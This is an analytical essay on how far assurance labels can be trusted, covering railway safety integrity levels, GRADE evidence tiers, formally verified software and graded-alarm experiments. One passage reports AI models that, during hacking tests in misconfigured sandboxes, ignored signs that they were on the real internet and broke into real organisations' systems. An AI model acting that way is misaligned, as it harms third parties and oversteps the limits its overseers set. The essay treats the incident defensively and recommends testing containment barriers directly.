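| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system. Because railway accidents attract so much attention, he took this to mean there had been none. He thought an accident rate of zero would be too optimistic, so he assumed one accident in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. He treated this as a reasonable upper bound, but it is not very cautious. If the true rate were that high, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents in that time. A bound with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

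SILs limit unsafe failures, and most unsafe failures don't lead to accidents. If a signal wrongly tells a train to proceed, there may be no other train in the way, or the driver may notice the danger in time. Short had first-hand accounts of three such failures, one of them during testing before the system entered service. If those were the only ones in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, within the SIL 4 band. But suppliers and railways don't publish their failure records, and those records are probably incomplete, since a signal failure is likely to go unnoticed if nobody is there to see it. The European Union Agency for Railways reports almost 500 unsafe signalling failures a year for 2011 to 2015, but its figure presumably covers every kind of signalling equipment, old and new.

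Short therefore used the ratio of incidents to accidents for trains passing signals at danger. Between 1992 and 2001, Britain had slightly more than 200 such incidents a year with the potential to cause an accident, and four accidents over the whole period, or about one accident per 500 incidents. Other railways might have a different ratio, so Short assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. Multiplying this by an accident rate of about 10⁻⁹ gives 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

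SIL 4 equipment may still perform better than SIL 2 equipment, because the calculation gives only the strongest claim that the data can support, and the real failure rate could be much lower. At 500 unsafe failures per assumed accident, Short would have needed 5 × 10¹⁰ hours, about 70 times as many as he had, to support a claim of even the highest failure rate that SIL 4 allows.

Short replies that many of the missing hours probably exist but that he couldn't count them. He had no figures for most types of interlocking, for metros, or for axle counters, which detect whether a train is on a section of track. Interlockings also control separate trackside units, and a single SSI interlocking can have up to 63. Short supposes that a full count would double the interlocking hours, and that 25 trackside units and 25 axle counters have operated for every interlocking. The total would then be about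 4.2 × 10¹⁰ hours and the unsafe failure rate about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this a conjecture. About 97% of the hours come from trackside units and axle counters, for which he has no deployment figures.

Better data on SIL 4 equipment could settle whether it meets its target, but not whether it fails less often than SIL 2 equipment. Short looked only at SIL 4 because it is more common on railways and easier to identify than the lower levels. A comparison would need records for several levels from equipment that does similar work, since engineers assign higher levels where there is more risk to reduce.

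Some of the interlockings are also older than the standards. Short includes them because the standards mainly codified what good engineers already did. That is a fair reason, but it means their record is better evidence for good engineering in general than for the grading scheme.

### What a quoted SIL claims

When someone says that a system "is SIL 2", they might be guaranteeing its rate of dangerous failures, estimating that rate, or describing how the developers worked. Redmill advises asking which of these the speaker means. Only the claim about how the developers worked is easy to check from documents. Redmill also cites Lindsay and McDermid's complaint that approaches to SILs offer little guidance on assessing whether a system has achieved its level.

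Redmill lists several other misuses. Some engineers count all failures when only the dangerous ones matter, which makes systems cost more than they need to. Others assume that a system that achieved a given SIL in one application will suit another application that requires the same SIL, even though a trivial difference in use can affect safety. Someone once told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The speaker was talking about IEC 61508, which does not allow such combinations, though a British defence standard does under strict rules about independence.

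People who quote SILs also tend to forget that a safety system can create hazards. A fire protection system that responds reliably to fires could still release a smothering gas into a room full of people when there is no fire. Redmill worries more broadly that the apparent simplicity of SILs encourages engineers to neglect the safety analysis that should come first. He points out that "SIL 2" is only shorthand for a target rate of dangerous failures, which an engineer could state instead.

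The same defence standard guards against overclaiming by limiting the reliability that designers can claim for a function at each level, however good they think it is. They can claim that failure of a single SIL 4 function is "remote" but not that it is "improbable". If they need "improbable", they have to add a second function.

Manufacturers of safety equipment often face less restraint. Summers (2008), an engineer at SIS-TECH, argues in Control Global that many devices have higher SIL claims than the process industry's data can support. She cites industry guidelines on pressure transmitters, in which manufacturers' theoretical times to dangerous failure were three to ten times longer than those in users' records. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so an error of that size could move a device by up to a whole level.

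The gap arises partly because the theoretical analyses assume almost perfect operating conditions. They exclude wear failures and treat plugging, corrosion and electrical interference as the user's responsibility. Summers concedes that the manufacturers are technically doing nothing wrong, because IEC 61508 lets them base a claim on predictive analysis without confirming it with field data.

Manufacturers also can't know how a customer will use a device. A burned-out coil in a solenoid valve is a safe failure in a plant that shuts down when the valve loses power, but a dangerous one in a plant where the valve needs power to trigger the shutdown. Summers thinks manufacturers should therefore publish the ways a device can fail and let users decide which are dangerous. She also wants users to reject any device that hasn't been shown to work reliably in a similar role where safety wasn't at stake.

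Her most serious accusation is that manufacturers manipulate the "safe failure fraction", the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected by its diagnostics. A higher fraction lets a manufacturer claim a higher SIL for a device without a backup. One valve had about 8.2 real failures per thousand valves a year, and its safe failure fraction was 59.2%, just below the 60% needed for SIL 2. The manufacturer also listed about 9.4 "no effect" failures, in which the valve could still do its job. Counting these as safe failures raised the fraction to 80.9%, enough for SIL 2, but the rate of undetected dangerous failures stayed at about 3.4 per thousand valves a year.

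The fraction can be higher for the worse of two devices. Suppose that over the same period one device has 100 failures, 95 of them safe or detected, and another has four, two of them safe or detected. The first scores 95% and the second 50%, but the first has five undetected dangerous failures and the second has two. Summers reports that it had become easier to certify an unreliable device with extensive diagnostics to SIL 3 than a reliable one without diagnostics. This is evidence that some claims are inflated, but she doesn't give failure rates by level, so it doesn't show that higher levels fail as often as lower ones.

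### Do GRADE's tiers predict which findings will last?

Medical grades are easier to test, because researchers keep running new trials of the same treatments. If high certainty means an estimate is close to the truth, new trials shouldn't change it much. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's version of GRADE defines the strength of evidence partly by how likely the findings are to remain stable. Some researchers still describe the grades this way, as in *Effects of mindfulness-based digital health interventions on BMI and weight-related behaviours* (2026), which explains "high" as meaning that further research is unlikely to alter the estimate.

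Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, asked 244 producers and users of systematic reviews to estimate the minimum likelihood that a finding in each tier would hold up as new studies appeared. The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. The researchers set the minimum for the tier below low at 0%, so its expected range of 0% to 33% partly reflects the survey's design.

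A larger group, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, then compared these expectations with actual results in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015). They started with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, had graded as high, each containing more than eight randomised trials. They prepared 160 summaries of the evidence as it had stood earlier, for instance after the first four or six trials. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the summaries, two to each, without knowing the final result. A finding counted as stable if it agreed with the final review on statistical significance and on the approximate size of the effect. The researchers used three definitions of "approximate".

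| Tier | Summaries | Share expected to be stable | Share that was stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Moderate | 68 | 61% to 85% | In line with expectations |
| Low | 51 | 34% to 60% | Higher than expected |
| Insufficient (very low) | 24 | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

The tiers differed much less than readers expected. The researchers used a C-index to measure how well the grades separated stable findings from unstable ones. The index is the share of all possible pairs of one stable and one unstable finding in which the stable finding had the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Random grades would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, and the confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.67.

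The shortfall in the top tier is weak evidence because it rests on only 17 summaries. The observed shares of 71% and 76% correspond to 12 and 13 stable findings. If the true share were 86%, a sample of 17 would contain 13 or fewer stable findings about 21% of the time, and 12 or fewer about 8% of the time.

The bottom tier may look more reliable than it is because Gartlehner and colleagues used only bodies of evidence that eventually received a high grade. This excluded treatments that looked promising in a few weak trials but never had strong evidence behind them, and a low grade might have been a useful warning about those. The final results also include the earlier trials, so the earlier and final results were bound to agree to some extent.

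The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect, which the researchers call moderate. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion or with a third person's help, but a grade that depends on who assigns it is unlikely to be a very good predictor.

### Wrong grades or wrong expectations?

One response is that the grades were fine but readers expected the wrong things from them, and Gartlehner and colleagues give this view some support. After seeing the results, they repeated the analysis using the figures within readers' expected ranges that were closest to the observed ones: 86% for high, 71% for moderate, 60% for low and 33% for insufficient. Calibration was then satisfactory on two of the three definitions of stability. Because they chose these figures to fit the data, other data would have to confirm them.

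Gartlehner and colleagues also conclude that many of the low and insufficient grades were too strict. A conference abstract on the same study, *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates* (Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues), attributes the poor result to grades that generally seemed too low. Two of the researchers belonged to the group that develops GRADE, so hostility to it doesn't explain these conclusions.

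Correcting readers' expectations can improve calibration, but the C-index would stay at 0.56 to 0.58 because it depends only on the order of the tiers. A doctor who learned that "insufficient" findings hold up about half the time would know the odds better, but would be little better at deciding which findings to doubt. Stricter or more lenient grading would help only if it better separated the findings that hold up from those that don't.

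A defender of GRADE could also object that stability is the wrong test. The usual definitions of the grades refer to how close an estimate is to the true effect, and a finding can be stable but wrong if every trial shares the same flaw. Gartlehner and colleagues used stability because researchers can rarely determine the true effect. The objection is fair, but accepting it makes the grades harder to check against any record.

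### What happened when Cochrane updated its reviews

*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared the original and updated versions of 207 Cochrane reviews, using real grades instead of reconstructed ones. The odds of changing were 2.1 times as high for low and very low grades as for moderate and high grades (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12). Nine of 39 very low grades rose to moderate or high, and no moderate or high grade fell to very low.

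This result is about changes in the grade, though, and a finding's grade can rise while its estimate stays the same. Too little data is one reason for a low grade, so new trials will often raise the grade without contradicting the earlier finding. The odds also come from comparing how many reviews moved up across the line between low and moderate with how many moved down. Among the reviews with usable effect sizes, 33 moved up and 16 moved down, and these numbers depend partly on how many reviews started on each side.

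Djulbegovic and colleagues then compared the size of the treatment effects in the original and updated reviews. On average, the effects barely differed, with a ratio of 1.02 both where the grade had risen and where it had fallen. They conclude that GRADE can't reliably separate accurate estimates from biased ones, and that current appraisal methods urgently need refinement.

That conclusion seems too strong. An average ratio near 1 shows only that the estimates didn't drift in one direction. Estimates graded low because of scarce data may be too high or too low, and such errors cancel out in an average. The confidence interval for the downgraded reviews was also very wide, from 0.44 to 2.37. In 71 cases the update added only one trial, although the results were similar whatever number of trials the analysis required.

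Flaws in trial design tend to push results in one direction. Earlier research cited by Djulbegovic and colleagues found that inadequate or unclear random sequence generation exaggerated treatment effects by 11%, and missing or unclear double-blinding by 13%. GRADE combines such flaws with imprecision and inconsistency in a single grade. Two findings can therefore have the same low grade when only one is likely to be exaggerated, so the reasons for a grade may be more useful to a reader than the grade itself.

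Cochrane reviews are also a hard test of GRADE because they contain mostly randomised trials. Some of the most damaging errors in medicine came from weaker kinds of study. In observational research, hormone replacement therapy appeared to reduce heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it before high-quality evidence indicated the opposite. Doctors also advised thousands of women with breast cancer to undergo highly toxic stem cell transplants because of a comparison with past patients, but randomised trials later overturned its findings. A scale that gave such evidence a low rating could be valuable even if it was poor at ranking sets of randomised trials.

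A more direct test from 2024 followed the primary outcomes of 150 Cochrane reviews through their updates and recorded whether each result kept the same direction and level of statistical significance.

| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) |

Findings in the top tier held up clearly more often than those in the other three tiers, where 86 of 121 (71%) held up. Top-tier estimates also changed less, typically by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 in the lower tiers. Below the top tier, the ranking was unreliable, and very low findings held up about as often as moderate ones. A simple count of limitations, such as risk of bias or imprecision, ranked the findings better. Results stayed the same in 93% of cases with no limitations, 75% with one, 68%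 with two and 62% with three.

The C-index for the four grades in the table is about 0.60, only slightly above the earlier study's figures. A scale can have a fairly dependable top tier and still score poorly overall if most items are in tiers with similar error rates. With two changes in 29 reviews, the top tier's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 23%.

High-grade findings may hold up better partly because they rest on more data. An updated review usually adds new trials to the old ones, and a few more trials change an estimate less when it is already based on many, even if all the trials share a flaw. This may also help explain why high-grade findings did better here than in the 2015 study, which compared early evidence with much larger final collections of trials. A doctor who wants to know whether a finding will survive the next update has good reason to trust "high" more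 than the other grades, but little reason to distinguish "moderate" from "very low".

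## What proof and enforcement have covered in real software

"Proven" and "enforced" are stronger labels than a high GRADE rating, because both are supposed to rule out a violation completely. Researchers who have looked hard for bugs in proven software have found very few in the parts the proofs cover, and quite a lot in the code just outside those parts.

### The parts of a machine-checked proof

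Suppose the tool in the engineer's queue has to prove that a script never writes outside its project folder. It needs a *specification*, a precise statement of that property and the assumptions behind it. It also needs a *model* of the environment, a mathematical description of what happens when the script calls the operating system to write a file. The proof is a chain of small logical steps showing that the script always has the property in the modelled environment. A program called a *proof checker* accepts the chain only if every step follows the rules of logic.

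With a good checker, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an excellent job for AI, since the checker will reject any nonsense a language model produces. The checker is a small program that has itself been proved correct, and Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

A valid proof can still mislead if its model of the file system is wrong. For example, file systems allow links, which look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else. If the model leaves links out, the checker will accept a proof that the script writes only inside the project folder, even if the real script writes through a link into the customer database.

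The "trusted computing base" is everything that must be right for the proof to be meaningful. It includes the specification, the model and the checker, and usually the operating system, the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. Most programs also contain unproven code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk.

### CompCert and its rivals

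CompCert is a C compiler, and most of its translation process has a machine-checked proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the C standard. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran every version and compared the results. If one compiler's version disagreed with the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

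In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But the six bugs that made CompCert mistranslate programs were all in its front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. One of them made a program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers, so these two did no harm.

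CompCert was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. Its main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test the early-2011 version and found no mistranslations, though they had found some in every other compiler they tested.

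This is strong evidence for the proven part, because Csmith concentrates on the middle stage, but weaker evidence for the rest of the compiler, because Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion. Testing also improved the unproven compilers. In one experiment, the newest version of LLVM, a widely used compiler, mistranslated only about two of a million random programs, partly because its developers had fixed bugs that Csmith found. An earlier version had mistranslated 7.5%, though, so an unproven compiler can get much worse between releases. A proof protects against this as long as the developers recheck it after every change.

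Regehr, one of the researchers, later returned to testing CompCert and pointed out that confidence in it also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The difficult part of such a system is its protocol, the rules by which the servers agree. The researchers spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the proven protocols and found none, though they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

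| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece and could crash when it didn't |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that every program had passed |

Several of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one.

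Researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about what the system's proof was supposed to guarantee. The software discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property, as they understood it, didn't include discarding duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear, which amounts to stating the scope on a label.

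The most worrying bug for anyone who relies on labels was in a tool that read the verifier's output. It read only the first message, which listed no errors, and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. When this happened, even a program with a deliberately false claim passed. The developer saw no warning, and verification took about as long as usual. On the four-verdict scale, "unverified" programs appeared as "proven". A second bug had a similar effect when a user interrupted the verification halfway.

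Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, a serious failure in systems meant to keep working when some servers fail. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs aimed to show only that the system wouldn't give wrong answers, not that it would keep responding. One of the crashes occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from the proven part. A server ran out of memory for a calculation when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't consider memory.

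The proofs still seem to have helped a lot. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unproven systems in real use, and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproven systems have many more features and users. Their explanation for the difference in protocol bugs is that one coding mistake is enough to make unproven code fail, while a proven component can fail only if its programmers also make a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides the first.

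Their results also suggest that an overseer cross-checking a "proven" item should focus on the kinds of code and specifications where they found the bugs, since reading proven code at random would mostly cover the parts least likely to be wrong. These areas typically came to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to set up an encryption key. Researchers had formally proved this handshake secure, but in 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack that lets attackers decrypt and forge traffic, as *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains.

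The weakness, which gengstah describes in *KRACK*, involves a repeated message. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and starts a counter that gives each encrypted packet a different number. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats under the same key. If the fourth message gets lost, the standard requires the access point to send the third one again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so it reuses numbers.

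The proof about the handshake was still valid, because KRACK doesn't reveal the key. The encryption protocol had a proof too, but Vanhoef (2017) said in a talk that nobody had proved the combination secure. A system isn't proven just because two of its parts are labelled "proven". Researchers who later modelled the handshake and the encryption together reproduced the attack in their model.

Vanhoef's other lesson was that somebody has to check that real code matches the abstract model. Version 2.6 of wpa_supplicant, a common Wi-Fi program, turned out to be vulnerable after all because its logic was so complicated. An overseer in 2016 could have read "WPA2 handshake: proven secure" and concluded that Wi-Fi traffic was private. The label would have been accurate, but the proof didn't establish that the traffic was private.

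### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project described in that paper, carried out with the company Theorem, the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

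The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Small test programs pass each input to some of a library's functions. The verification project turned these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries, whereas the proofs cover every input up to 64 MB. There are more than 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, so fuzzing could not try them all.

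Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. It sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything. The proof then applies only to the repaired version, so an engineer who still runs the old one has the bug and can't rely on the proof.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, which nobody is going to read. That is fine if the proof checker works, but it changes what a cross-check involves. The engineer has to read the specification and the assumptions instead. Without these, a result from the project might appear in the queue like this:

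> **Proven:** this library is memory-safe.

The details in OpenNET and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) support a longer label:

The proof shows that this test program, compiled for a RISC-V processor and running in a single thread, exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. It assumes that the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate. It doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, other processors, programs with several threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, hardware faults, or whether the output is correct.

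The longer label can change the decision. If the engineer's server has an x86 processor and uses the library in several threads, the proof doesn't apply, and the server's copy is strictly "unverified". The proof is still encouraging, because the verified version and the server's copy share their source code, so a memory error in one would often be in the other.

The restriction to one processor comes from proving things about compiled code. As Yang and colleagues pointed out, a faulty compiler can undermine a proof about source code, including seL4's. A proof about the machine instructions doesn't depend on the compiler, but it applies only to those instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on compiled code and describes a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to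 model than RISC-V but much more common.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, for instance by sending a slightly wrong invoice, so a proof that it never crashes doesn't rule out logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes these bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

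Parts of the 123-library project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. More than 1.7 million random programs were run on both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The comparison was necessary because a proof can't show that its specification describes Python correctly.

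Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but recent failures fit the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found. For example, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a different, verified version of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unproven code that Lean programs rely on while they run.

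Announcements can also be broader than the proofs behind them. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify the correctness of all core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, found that the work had proved strong properties of certain parts, with some known limits and other gaps discovered only later. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

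### When the enforcement is missing

An "enforced" verdict doesn't require anyone to understand the script, but it depends entirely on the mechanism that does the blocking. That mechanism has to cover every way the script could cause the forbidden action. A monitor that watches only the script's own writes, for example, will miss a file that the script gets another program to write. The mechanism also has to be switched on and correctly configured wherever the script runs.

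AI companies test how well their models can break into computers by giving them practice targets in closed environments. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such tests. According to the instructions for each test, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environments had left the connection open. All the environments came from the same outside partner.

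Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked. It also faults the models, which tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. This behaviour would have been much less dangerous with the isolation that the people running the tests wrongly believed was in place.

The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. Such a failure is easy to miss because a missing barrier looks the same as a working one that has had nothing to block. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test runs in which it thought internet access was possible and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in another group of runs with internet access that it had overlooked. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

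Random checks of individual runs would have been a poor safeguard here. The first three incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 500 from the 141,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Testing the barrier itself makes more sense. A small program inside the environment can try to reach the internet before each test, and the test should go ahead only if the attempt fails. Fonseca and colleagues recommend the same approach for verifiers, which they tested with programs that should fail. Such a check can quickly reveal that a barrier is switched off, but it can't show that the barrier is complete because it covers only the routes it tries.

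## Laboratory experiments with graded alarms

An accurate label helps only if people respond differently and sensibly to its tiers. Psychologists have tested this with alarms in simulated workplaces, where they control which verdicts are wrong and can record every click. Participants generally treated the tiers differently. This often reduced unnecessary interventions, but there is much less evidence that it helped participants catch more faults.

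### One threshold or two

Suppose a sensor in a chemical plant checks containers of the finished product for a fault. Readings from good containers form a bell curve around one average, and readings from faulty containers form another around a higher average. The curves overlap, so some readings could come from either kind of container. In signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures the sensor's quality as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a larger d′ means less overlap.

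A two-state alarm shows red above a single threshold and green below it. A low threshold catches nearly every faulty container but also flags many good ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. Designers usually choose a low threshold because they fear missed faults. Operators then see so many false alarms that they start to ignore the alarm, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

A likelihood alarm adds a second, higher threshold. A reading above both thresholds triggers an alarm, and a reading between them triggers only a warning. The operator learns more about what the sensor measured, without needing a better sensor. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this design in the journal *Human Factors* in 1988.

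Alarms grade danger and assurance labels grade safety, so a green light corresponds to "proven" and a red one to "failed". Over-trusting an assurance label corresponds to accepting a false green. Acting on a red alarm without checking it is more like an engineer rejecting a "failed" script unread. Most of the experiments measured responses to red and amber, so they give better evidence about the bottom of an assurance scale than about the top.

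### The simulated chemical plant

The clearest evidence of how people use the extra stage comes from an experiment at the Technische Universität Berlin, published in *Human Factors* in 2014. Its 60 participants did two tasks at once. They ordered chemicals, which meant subtracting one number from another, and they monitored an alarm system that tested a new container every eight seconds. For each container, they could click "repair" or let it pass.

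Half the participants had a two-state alarm and half had a three-stage likelihood alarm. Half of each group could also click "check" to open a picture with 15 marks for a good container or 16 for a faulty one, so a careful check showed for certain which it was. Everyone first practised on 60 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, to learn how much to trust each verdict.

Both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The likelihood alarm divided them into 16 alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 warnings, about 15 of them true.

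| | Two-state alarm | Likelihood system: warning | Likelihood system: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these verdicts that were true | 43% | 29% | 88% |
| Repaired, when no check was available | 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked, when a check was available | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without a check, when one was available | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When participants could not check, they made fewer wrong decisions with the likelihood alarm than with the two-state alarm. The option to check greatly reduced errors with both systems and removed the difference between them. Users of the likelihood alarm also completed more orders, whether or not they could check. The researchers conclude that checking slowed ordering only for users of the two-state alarm, but their test found no significant difference in the effect of checking between the two systems.

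Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more than the two-state alarm. But among those who could check, trust in the likelihood alarm fell during the session, while trust in the two-state alarm rose. One explanation the researchers suggest is that users of the likelihood alarm mostly checked warnings, which were usually false, and so underrated the system. An engineer who opens only the odd-looking scripts would also underrate the system that labels them.

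### Was it reasonable to leave alarms unchecked?

The payoffs suggest that it was. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container. A participant who repaired after all 16 alarms without checking would make two needless repairs and lose an average of 0.25 points per alarm. That is a sixth of the value of an order, so a check was worth making only if it took less than a sixth of the time of an order. Participants had at most 15 seconds for each order, so a check had to take less than 2.5 seconds to be worthwhile.

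For a warning, the best unchecked response was to let the container pass. This missed 15 faults in 52 warnings, an average loss of 0.58 points per warning, so a check was worth up to 5.8 seconds. The researchers describe the check as neither difficult nor very time-consuming, but opening a picture and telling 15 marks from 16 probably took longer than the 2.5 seconds that checking an alarm was worth. Under the checking rule, operators should then check warnings and skip checking alarms. Even if the check took less than 2.5 seconds, skipping it for ten alarms lost only 2.5 points, less than the value of two orders.

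Under the same payoffs, participants without a check seem to have acted less sensibly. A needless repair cost as much as a missed fault, so they should have repaired only when a fault was more likely than not. Two-state alarms were correct 43% of the time, so the best policy was to ignore them all, which would have led to 29 errors per 100 containers. Participants repaired after 70% of them, which implies about 36 errors. With the likelihood alarm, the best policy was to obey every alarm and ignore every warning, which would have led to 17 errors. Participants' response rates imply about 24. The second threshold therefore prevented about 12 errors per 100 containers, as many as it would have for an ideal decision-maker, although participants used both systems badly.

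The participants' mistake with the warnings is called probability matching. About 29% of warnings were true, and participants made repairs after 31% of all warnings. Because they couldn't tell which warnings were true, they responded wrongly to about 42% of them. Ignoring every warning would have been wrong 29% of the time.

People are less likely to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability when the alarm is nearly always right. In one experiment in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), the share of participants who obeyed almost every alarm rose from 8% when half the alarms were true to 90% when nine in ten were. Wiczorek and Manzey found a similar pattern in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, which tested 56 people on five alarm systems whose alarms were true between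 10% and 90% of the time. Participants obeyed more than 90% of alarms if at least 70% were true. Below that, their response rates roughly followed their own estimates of how often the alarm was right. These estimates were fairly accurate, but too low for the best systems and too high for the worst. Participants' reported trust in the alarm did not explain the link between their estimates and their behaviour, which is another reason not to infer behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

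In a separate experiment, operators relied on a decision aid more appropriately, and scored higher, when they knew how often its verdicts were right than when they knew its hit rate. A hit rate is the share of faults that trigger an alarm, and it can be high even if most alarms are false. For the same reason, an engineer deciding whether to open a script needs to know the error rate of the script's tier.

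The gain in the Berlin experiment came from avoiding needless repairs. Judging by the average response rates, participants with the likelihood alarm would have let through 10 or 11 of the faulty containers it had flagged, and participants with the two-state alarm about nine. In most real plants, a missed fault is much worse than an unnecessary repair. If a missed fault were five times as bad, operators who could not check the warnings should repair after every one, and a label that encouraged them to ignore most warnings would do harm.

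### How many stages?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used the same simulated plant to compare alarms with two, three and four stages. The 44 students who took part had no way to check the alarms' verdicts. After practising, they learned the true share of correct verdicts at each stage.

| System | Verdict | Share true | Repaired |
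|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Each extra stage reduced the number of wrong decisions. Again, the likelihood alarms reduced needless repairs, with no significant difference in missed faults, but this time they didn't help participants complete more orders.

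The fourth stage could not have helped an ideal decision-maker under these payoffs. An amber warning was equally likely to be true or false, so the best possible result was 17 errors with either three or four stages. Participants probably gained because the yellow warnings were unlikely enough to be true that they could ignore them. With three stages, they faced 52 warnings that all looked the same and acted on some of them more or less at random.

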